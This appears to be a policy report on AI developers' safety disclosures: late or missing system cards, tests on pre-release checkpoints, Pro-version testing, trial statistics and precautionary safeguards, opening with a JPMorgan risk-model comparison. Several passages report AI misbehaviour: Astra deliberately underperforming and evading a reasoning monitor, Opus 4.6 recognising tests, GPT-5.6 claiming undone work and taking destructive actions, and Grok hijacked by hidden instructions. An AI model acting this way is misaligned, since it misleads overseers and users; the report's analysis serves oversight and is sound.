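JPMorgan discovered errors in its implementation of the model in early May, according to its slides for investors, *CIO Task Force Update*. The bank went back to the old model, which put the average VaR for the same quarter at $129 million. On 10 May it disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. JPMorgan also stated in its quarterly report, filed that day, that its disclosure controls had been effective at the end of March. The loss eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

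On 14 January 2013 JPMorgan Chase accepted formal orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC. It told investors that many of the actions in the orders were consistent with its own recommendations, and that it had completed or begun a number of them.

### What a register could have caught

A register would have been most useful for the unfinished automation. Listed with an owner and a due date, that item would have been overdue almost as soon as the model came into use, and by about three months in early May. A risk committee that saw the entry could have asked why one of the bank's main risk figures still came from a spreadsheet that the bank's own reviewers distrusted. Three years later, in SR 15-18, the Federal Reserve told banks to pay extra attention to any manual procedure in capital planning and to include post-installation checks in their change controls.

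An empty field for compensating controls in the register might also have prompted someone to ask why there were none, though it would not have guaranteed that anyone thought of one. The bank could have run the old and new models side by side and used the higher figure until the automation was finished. The investment office would then have stayed over its limit, and somebody would have had to choose between cutting the positions and openly accepting more risk.

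VaR was below the limit when the temporary allowance expired, but the bank had changed how it measured VaR in the meantime, so this was weak evidence for closing the exception. A sensible rule would be to close an exception only on the measure in use when it opened, unless somebody independent has checked the new one.

Nobody knew the formula was wrong, so nobody could have entered the error in a register. Automation might have removed it or copied it into better software. Somebody had to check the calculation line by line to find it.

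Even a correct VaR would not have predicted a $6 billion loss, because VaR estimates the loss on a fairly bad day and the portfolio lost money for months. A register of model exceptions also would not have revealed that traders were valuing their positions too favourably. The subcommittee concluded that they did this to hide losses, and the bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because of those valuations.

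It is also far from certain that anyone would have acted on an overdue entry. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The bank's systems had recorded them, but the portfolio kept growing for most of that period.

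## Safety reports published late or not at all

When AI developers have released a model without its safety report, outsiders have usually not known who was responsible for the report or when it was due. A bank's exception register records both for a missing document. Developers have defended the missing reports by calling the release experimental, denying that the model was at the frontier, or pointing to tests they had run but not yet published.

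### Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's releases of early 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. The model card is dated 16 April, 22 days later. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, a Fortune article published on 9 April, that the card was still missing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming".

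Critics accused Google of breaking its promises, an accusation Google called "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. At the White House in July 2023, Google had pledged to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar pledges under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither article mentions a deadline in any of the pledges, so Google could argue that it kept its word by publishing a report three weeks after launch. But most people who heard the 2023 pledge would probably have expected the report to come out with the model.

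The first card was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its testing or had adopted a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. Meta's card for Llama 4, released around the same time, drew similar complaints about length and detail.

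Google's statement on testing doesn't establish that the company had finished its tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, by 25 March. The spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", though this list wasn't necessarily complete. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), assurance evaluations are checks by staff outside the development team, mainly on whether the model follows content policies. Google describes its dangerous-capability tests separately. It also writes that its earlier results for Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that version 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level.

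The results appear in the version of the card that Google updated on 9 May. The March model had solved 21 of 48 challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests. It did not reach any critical capability level, but it did reach the alert threshold for helping cyberattackers. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The late card therefore covered a model that had set off an alert under Google's own rules, though the alert did not require Google to withhold it.

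OpenAI had a similar delay earlier in 2025. It first released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports, weeks before publishing the system card, as Nolan and Kahn reported. In April, OpenAI said it did not plan to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model".

### Grok 4 and its successors

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. The company had not joined the White House pledge but had signed the Seoul commitments, which included transparency about risk assessments. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

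A card for Grok 4 did appear later. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reuses a refusal test from "the Grok 4 model card". The Grok 4.20 card is a proper safety report, with results on biology, cyberattacks, deception and obedience to harmful requests. But xAI notes in it that the model was already available to the public and doesn't say when it became available.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the combined company, SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that the model came with no model card or safety benchmarks. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, again without a model card, according to Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026).

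Both reports are weak evidence. They come from the same site, which credits Park as a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer, and they describe only launch day. xAI may well have published cards for these two models later, as it eventually did for Grok 4. Given the company's record, it is plausible that the models launched without cards, but anyone claiming that xAI never documented them would need to check its current publications.

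### The count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The count covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Nine models, or 1.1%, had results available at or before launch.

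A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a specific matter, such as harmful answers, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). A general statement that the developer had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not count. For example, DeepSeek states in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). That statement does not show how any particular DeepSeek model performed.

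SemiAnalysis also did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. This is reasonable because a smaller version may behave differently, but it lowers the percentages considerably. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would score 10%, while a company that released a single model with equally thorough tests would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies' safety by these percentages, because the companies name and divide their versions differently.

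The total also includes 116 research models and releases that are up to five years old, so 3.6% is a poor guide to how developers treat their most important launches. But old and minor models do not explain the whole gap. In *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reports that 93% of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also had no published results. Only three documents included tests for cyber or biological capabilities. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

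The press figures do not quite add up. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases and matched results for 31, and the press reports do not explain the other 13. These may be borderline cases, such as releases whose results SemiAnalysis could not tie to one version, but this is a guess. The timing is also unclear for six of the 31. Nine had results by launch, and Antipov reports that 16 received them afterward, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Neither gap changes the overall picture much, since even if all 13 unexplained releases had published results, the share with results would be only 5.1%.

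SemiAnalysis warned that the companies may have run tests privately, and there is good reason to think that many in China did. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* explains that developers there have had to file all public-facing generative models with regulators before launch since 2023. The filing requires a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, so some safety work exists that the public cannot read.

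But these filings are a poor substitute for a system card. The register usually lists a model family once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and most updates are not recorded. Qian also describes the system as a way to monitor AI's effect on public discourse and social stability. A model could presumably satisfy a regulator on those points without anyone testing whether it can help build a weapon.

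Outside testing doesn't always make a model's risks public either. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the Chinese institute CAICT has found high safety and security risks in Chinese models, but most of the results it reports don't name the model. A business choosing between two models might learn that one of the tested models has a serious weakness without learning which one.

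SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably do better, since they have published cards for some major launches, but under the same rule Gemini 2.5 Pro would count as late and GPT-4.1 would have no result at launch.

### Calling a release experimental

Google treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as an early version that did not yet need full documentation. It promised to publish one detailed technical report per model family, with the report for the 2.5 series to come after those models became generally available.

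The public could already use the model through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits. Kahn and Nolan reported that Google had also said it was making the model widely available to American college students. A student seeking help writing malicious software would have been using the same model whether Google called it experimental or finished. Limits on use can reduce how much harm one person does, but they rarely matter if a single good answer is enough to cause the harm.

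Google also changed the March model's label. An earlier version of the model card called it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In May Google renamed it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from a newer version, which became the "Preview".

Google had a sensible reason not to write a long report in March. It was still changing the model, so a full technical report would soon have been out of date. The version labelled 6 May scored 76% on one coding test, up from 70% six weeks earlier. But that is a reason to publish a short card at launch, and Google showed in May that it could produce one quickly. It updated the card three days after the date in the new version's name, though this took less work because it relied on many of the March results.

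Calling a release "experimental" would be a good reason to publish its safety report late or not at all if the release were small. Google DeepMind's current framework, for example, relaxes its testing rules for releases to a few trusted testers. The label is not a good reason when a model is launched to the public.

### Calling a model "not frontier"

OpenAI based its argument about GPT-4.1 on a comparison with its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. It did publish a safety report for those two models when it released them that week.

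The comparison was accurate. In the scores Google collected for its own model card, o3 got 83% on difficult science questions and 69% on fixing real software bugs, while GPT-4.1 got 66% and 55%. If o3 is below a threshold for dangerous capability, GPT-4.1 is probably below it too.

GPT-4.1 was probably also outside the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. If no other rule required a safety report, releasing the model without one was not an exception.

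Still, the argument covers only what a model can do, and a safety report also describes which requests the model refuses. Developers train and filter each model separately, so test results for o3 cannot show whether GPT-4.1, though less capable, refuses fewer dangerous requests or is easier to jailbreak.

OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found certain risks below the threshold for blocking release. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. A two-page note with both models' scores on the dangerous-capability tests would have addressed most of this concern and helped customers who were switching from GPT-4o.

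A deeper problem with using "frontier" as the test is that it describes how a model ranks against others, while a capability threshold describes what the model can do. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon remains dangerous after its developer releases a stronger one. As the best models improve, a rule based on rank would excuse developers from reporting on models more capable than those that needed a report a year earlier.

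### Tests finished but not written up

The most believable of the three reasons is that a public report takes time to prepare, because the developer has to check the figures and remove details that would help an attacker. This was Google's first explanation for the missing Gemini card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

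Google says its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance evaluations and made the release decisions. The council presumably had a written summary of the results, and if so, Google could have published a shortened version on launch day. If there was no summary, the review was probably less thorough than Google's description implies.

While Grok 4 had no model card, users could already use the full model for any task xAI allowed, and the only public evidence of dangerous-capability testing was a social media post by an adviser. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks had an interest in criticising a competitor, but his questions were basic and a model card would have partly answered them.

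A developer can always finish the report before launching. Google would have had to wait about three weeks, and it may have worried that the delay would put it behind OpenAI and other competitors. That is a commercial reason, and it would be more honest to present it as one. US bank supervisors accept urgency as a reason, but they still expect the bank to tell people about the model's limitations.

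### What a late report costs, and what it leaves open

The Grok 4.20 card shows what customers may miss while they wait for a safety report. xAI reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, but failed to refuse about 30% of the time when testers gave it malicious tasks to carry out as an agent, such as fraud or harassment. In another test, instructions hidden in the material it was working on hijacked it in 33% of attempts. A company that wanted Grok to read and answer its customers' emails would have good reason to check the hijacking rate before connecting the model to its systems.

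The card also contains a warning for businesses that write their own standing instructions for the model. When those instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of xAI's test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes the rise to the model's improved ability to follow instructions. Businesses that had upgraded from Grok 4 for that improvement might not have expected it to increase compliance with misuse.

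Even a short delay can make a report much less useful, because developers replace models so quickly. SemiAnalysis found a median delay of 42 days among late Chinese reports. Google's updated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 42 days after the first release, and Grok 4.6 came out 34 days after Grok 4.5. A report on Grok 4.5 that was 42 days late would have come out after Grok 4.6.

A developer also has less freedom to respond to a bad result once customers depend on the model. Before launch, it can postpone the release or add a filter without disrupting anyone's work. Adding a filter after launch may break products that customers have built, and withdrawing the model would be embarrassing. Staff who write the report weeks after launch may also be tempted to treat an ambiguous result as harmless because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

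The timing of a safety report is not evidence of whether a model is safe. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, but Google found that the model was below every critical capability level. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 was on time, and it described a model that claimed to have done work it had not done and took destructive actions beyond what users intended, according to Park. Because the card was on time, customers could at least plan for those faults.

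Testing for a model card might also have missed some of Grok 4's problems. Shortly after launch, xAI found that when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop both behaviours, as Nolan reported. A test for political bias might have revealed the second problem, but few testers would have thought to ask the model for its surname.

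## Safety tests run on a version other than the one released

Even a system card published on launch day may rest partly on tests of an earlier version of the model. The invented developer Northfell, for example, tested N5's cyber skills and then trained the model for two more weeks. Real cases are mostly milder, and outsiders usually know about them because the developers disclosed them. Readers still have to work out how far a result from one version applies to another.

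### What can change between test and launch

Further training can add skills to a model. It can also make the model refuse more often, which lowers its test scores without removing any knowledge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making a biological weapon. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, above the expert baseline of 80%. A checkpoint from before the last round of refusal training could therefore score well above the released model even if both had the same knowledge.

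The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything, can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company trained the model to ask for confirmation before taking risky actions on a user's computer. The system prompt contains the policy on when to ask, and businesses that build on the model can write their own policy. Test results obtained with OpenAI's policy may not hold for a product with a looser one.

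Developers also give models new tools and uses after release. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card that covers "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A model that runs all day as an agent has many more chances to do damage than the same model in a chat window, so tests of its chat answers cover only part of the risk.

Developers often deliberately use different safeguards outside the model, such as filters, in testing than at launch. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters when SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5. Switching off filters makes sense for measuring what a model knows, but it makes refusals hard to judge. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but it had measured GPT-5.4 with the filters on, so it drew no clear conclusion about how well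 GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts in public use.

The last difference is how much computing the model may use for each answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let GPT-5.5 process up to 50 million tokens (fragments of text) in each attempt at a short hacking task, and up to 100 million in longer simulated attacks. Performance was still improving at those limits, so an attacker who let the model use more tokens might get more out of it than the institute did.

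OpenAI (2025) warned in its GPT-4.5 system card that figures for the public model might vary slightly with "system updates, final parameters, system prompt, and other factors". The differences can also grow after launch. When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones, it may use the latest versions of the older models, whose scores may differ from those published at launch. A customer who reads an old card may be using a model that has changed since the card was published.

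### What outside testers received

METR evaluated an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 that the public never used, and had access to it for seven days. It ran quick experiments with software it had tuned for o1, a different OpenAI model. The results seemed consistent with the internal figures OpenAI shared, which placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. This suggests that METR's checkpoint was not wildly different from the versions OpenAI had tested.

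Anthropic gave the UK institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. For Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, the institute had three working days, which limited how deeply it could test, whichever version it had. Both timings come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that quotes the developers' system cards. An AI model did the research for the list and its compiler made spot checks, so its entries are worth checking against the cards.

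Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. The model recognized that it was being tested so often that the results meant little. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time to design and decided not to give a formal assessment. Repeating the same tests on the released version would probably not have helped, since that version may have been just as good at recognizing them.

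Apollo's decision counts as neither a pass nor a fail. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had listed external testing among the evidence that the model had no dangerous hidden goals. Apollo's work can't have added much to that evidence, although a reader who only counted the organisations with access might assume it did.

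Testers of GPT-5.5 received different versions. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, before OpenAI published the system card on 23 April. SecureBio ran its question-and-answer tests only on the later checkpoint, which scored 52% on a test of practical virology, higher than any human expert who had taken it. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with both checkpoints. According to OpenAI, the checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the deployed version. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received a "representative launch checkpoint" and a second one that refused less often.

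"Slightly" and "representative" may both be accurate, but they are the developer's own judgements, and OpenAI gives no numbers for them. Testers may have to trust these judgements. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, gives results for a checkpoint that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". Developers could make these judgements easier to check by giving every checkpoint an identifier and listing in the system card which checkpoint each test used.

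The companies' own tests seem to match the released model more often. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safety testing of several leading models and reported that the final rounds used the released version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and GLM-4.6 (from the Chinese company Z.ai). It did not say this about Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 4, perhaps only because Google and Meta did not address the point.

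Anthropic finished its testing of Sonnet 4.5 on the released version, while the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI tested the launched model and METR tested an earlier one. The mismatch mainly affects outside tests, which readers have most reason to trust because the testers have no product to sell.

Some of this testing on early versions is justified, because a tester who wants a month with a model has to start on an early version unless the developer finishes the model and then delays its release. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before launch, which is about as long as the EU's code of practice recommends for most evaluations. METR argued in the GPT-4.5 card that tests of a fully trained model allow only limited assurances, and that testing during development may be important. The sensible arrangement is to do the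 slow work early and repeat a small part of it on the final version, as SecureBio planned to do.

Late access to a model can leave safety tests unfinished. The UK institute had limited time to study whether people could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning, and it did not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. In the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. The institute could not tell whether customers would have the same problem. If they did, the summaries would often be unavailable to anyone relying on them to monitor Astra.

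Contracts can also limit what testers publish. METR did its GPT-5 evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR said it had not given this right of approval to any other developer or for any other report. A tester under such terms may not be free to describe every difference between the version it tested and the one released.

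### The dispute over OpenAI's Pro models

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models for difficult work. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing power to try several approaches to a problem in parallel. People outside OpenAI think the system then picks the best result. Because the training is identical, the dispute is over whether extra computing power alone calls for new safety tests.

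The practice began in 2025 with o3-pro, when OpenAI referred readers to the system card for o3, saying the two shared an underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model is not the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would barely differ, it should say so.

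OpenAI disclosed that it did not repeat most of its GPT-5 safety tests on the Pro version, and called the results for the standard reasoning version "strong proxies." It did test the Pro version separately for biology, because the standard version was close to the High threshold and extra computing might raise the scores. This rule is reasonable, but in applying it OpenAI conceded that a proxy can fail when a model is near a threshold.

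On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two researchers then published a post claiming that GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card and that, as far as they could tell, OpenAI had released it without any safety evaluations. They had become interested after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper version while testing another model. GPT-5.2 Pro scored much higher than they expected.

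The researchers corrected the post after readers pointed out problems. They acknowledged that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that others had already complained about it. They also accepted that the Pro models were probably the standard models with extra software around them. They crossed out their claim that the safety community had largely ignored the issue, but still recommended that independent teams quickly test such releases, partly because OpenAI itself had found it worth testing GPT-5 Pro on biology.

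OpenAI's defenders can reasonably argue that a safety review of the standard model should already account for repeated attempts, since anyone can ask that model the same question many times and have another model choose the best answer. Some of OpenAI's tests do account for this. In its hacking challenges for GPT-4.5, OpenAI counted a task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, and a score of this kind already includes much of what a Pro version could add.

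Still, a test that allows one answer per question does not include this effect. SecureBio's figures for GPT-5.2 suggest the effect can be noticeable. On a test of rare expert knowledge in biology, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% and the standard version 56.2%, though the margin of error on the Pro score was 3.8 points. The critics thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because of OpenAI's filters, but they objected to the missing information.

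In the GPT-5.5 card, published in April, OpenAI again used the phrase "strong proxies", but added that it tests the Pro version separately where the extra computing could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. It also published some of the scores. On a biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%. On the questions about practical problems in making a biological weapon, the Pro version scored 81.67%, just above the expert baseline of 80%, while the standard version scored below the baseline.

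The Pro version exceeded the baseline by only one question. According to the later Astra card, the test has 60 questions, so 81.67% is 49 correct answers and the baseline is 48. The difference had no practical effect, because OpenAI was already applying its High safeguards for biology to GPT-5.5. But if a developer had relied on the standard version's score to justify weaker safeguards, that justification would not have held for the Pro version.

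The original complaint was too strong, because OpenAI had a system card for the underlying model and gave a reason for relying on it. The narrower complaint is valid but, as with GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have addressed most of it by publishing a few scores.

### What a clean set of trials can prove

Suppose Northfell sends its March checkpoint 300 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses every one. The model may still comply with such requests occasionally. If it did so 1% of the time, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Northfell can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately.

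This limit applies only to the March checkpoint. Northfell then trains the model further and tries 60 requests on the released version, again without a failure. Three divided by 60 is 5%, so the recheck alone cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 5%. If the extra training had raised the rate from 1% to 3%, the recheck would still have had about a 16% chance of finding no failures, because 0.97^60 is about 0.16.

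Northfell can add the two sets of trials together only if both versions fail equally often, and it ran the recheck because it did not know whether they do. If they do, the 360 clean trials give an upper limit of about 0.8% on the failure rate. Without relying on the old results, Northfell needs about 300 clean trials on the released version to show that it fails less than 1% of the time.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what real attackers would try. If Northfell had sent 30 different requests ten times each, it would have learned less about requests it had not thought of. OpenAI similarly warns in the GPT-4.5 card that its usual method of calculating margins of error captures chance variation between repeated attempts at the same problem, but not all of the variation between problems. The margins can be too narrow when a success rate is close to 0% or 100%.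 If there were no failures at all, a method that only resamples the observed attempts would give a margin of zero.

Attackers can also try repeatedly, so a 1% failure rate gives them a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 100 independent attempts. For this reason, OpenAI reports some of Astra's jailbreak resistance results by the number of attempts allowed. If the attacker gets ten attempts, for instance, the model passes only if it withstands all ten.

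The same arithmetic shows how much a Pro version can gain. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task 10% of the time. If the Pro version makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct one, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. An evaluator who tested single attempts would report 10%, although the customer would get 57% from the same underlying model.

Real gains are usually smaller, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. On the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would have been 99.6%. The institute measured 90.5%, with a margin of error of almost 13 points because there were so few tasks.

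The system must also recognise which of its answers is correct. If it did so only half the time, the 57% would fall to about 28%. This probably matters less in hacking, where the model can often run an attack and see whether it works, than in biology, where checking may require a laboratory. Extra computing is therefore a stronger reason to repeat cyber tests than to repeat tests of laboratory protocols, although GPT-5.5 Pro's scores show that it can matter in biology too.

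### When an earlier result still holds

Whether an old result still applies depends on what the developer changed and what the test measured. The following is a rough guide.

| Change after the test | Results that probably still hold | Tests to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Training that adds skills | Few in the areas it affects | Capability tests in those areas; refusal tests generally |
| Training to refuse more | Capability results from a variant that rarely refuses | Refusal and jailbreak tests |
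| New system prompt | Knowledge tests | Refusals; behaviour when acting as an agent |
| New tools or longer running time | Knowledge tests | Multi-step tasks; resistance to hijacking |
| Different filters | Tests of the model without filters | Tests of the whole product |
| More computing per answer | Results far below a threshold | Capability tests near a threshold |

How far a result is from the threshold matters in every row. If the threshold is 60%, a model that scores 15% can go through a good deal of extra training and stay below it, but one that scores 57% might cross it after a few more days. OpenAI followed this logic when it repeated the biology tests for GPT-5 Pro.

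Many tests take little effort to repeat. OpenAI ran its automated tests for dangerous capabilities on GPT-4.5 throughout training and on early checkpoints, then ran a final set "on the launched model". That final set can also help interpret slower outside evaluations. If the checkpoint that METR used and the launched model had nearly the same automated scores, METR's findings would probably apply to the launched model. If the scores differed, METR would have had a reason to ask for more time.

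Developers can reuse even some of the work done by human testers. An expert may need days to find a jailbreak but only minutes to try it on a new version. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and also ran new automated attacks. A developer who only replays old attacks may conclude that a new version is safer when attackers just need to look for new weaknesses. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse than Astra on one fixed set of attacks partly because the set was built to defeat earlier models.

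Some releases involve one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Tests of Mythos's abilities are therefore a good guide to what Fable could do if its safeguards failed, but Anthropic has to test the safeguards themselves on Fable.

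The argument is weaker when a developer compares two different models. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argued partly from its judgement that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low risk from misaligned behaviour. It wrote that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying traits. Anthropic also evaluated Opus 5 itself. But a model that is no more capable overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

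OpenAI used a similar argument for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biological research model that it made by training GPT-5.5 further. OpenAI tested the model's biological abilities but published no new results in other areas, arguing that its abilities there were comparable to those of GPT-5.5 and that it had received the same safety training. This is plausible, and OpenAI offered the model only to vetted organisations, but readers cannot check whether the abilities were comparable without the test scores.

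## Stricter safeguards adopted when tests are inconclusive

A developer can run every test in its framework on the exact version it plans to release and still be unable to say whether the model is above a capability threshold. It may then treat the model as above the threshold and apply the stricter safeguards until it has better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used this approach, called precautionary classification, mostly for biology.

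### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Suppose Northfell asks N5 to break into a well-defended test server. If N5 succeeds without having seen the answer, Northfell knows the model can do it. If N5 fails, Northfell knows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that much time.

Developers use easier tests to rule out a capability. A model that cannot fix mistakes in a routine laboratory procedure probably cannot guide a novice through making a virus, so failing a test of routine procedures can be enough to rule out that capability. Suppose Northfell thinks there is a 10% chance that N5 is above the biology threshold, and that 99% of models above the threshold pass the easy test, compared with 20% of models below it. If N5 fails, the chance that it is above the threshold drops to about 0.1%.

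As models improve, nearly all of them pass. If 95% of the models below the threshold now pass too, a pass raises Northfell's estimate only from 10% to 10.4%. The test has become almost worthless, but Northfell still has no proof that N5 can help anyone build a weapon. To find out, it would need a test closer to the real task, such as a study of whether novices do better laboratory work with the model's help. Anthropic noted in 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold.

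Low scores have also become harder to trust. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Astra underperformed on instruction, so the result doesn't show that it hid anything in its real tests.

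### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. But Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 was over the threshold when it launched the model.

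Anthropic called its decision to apply stronger safeguards precautionary, though its policy left it little choice. According to Anthropic, the policy required these safeguards unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below a threshold, so the release was not an exception to the policy. Anthropic did choose to start early. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to protect its next top model this way even if it had not yet found the protections necessary.

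A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that a developer treats as if it had. The distinction makes no difference to a user whose request gets blocked, but the provisional status was easier for Anthropic to reverse, since it could return Opus 4 to the weaker safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

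The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered more than that. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. It put more than 100 security controls in place, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are large files, so the limit would make a thief copying them easier to catch.

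OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a tool that can carry out tasks such as booking travel. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

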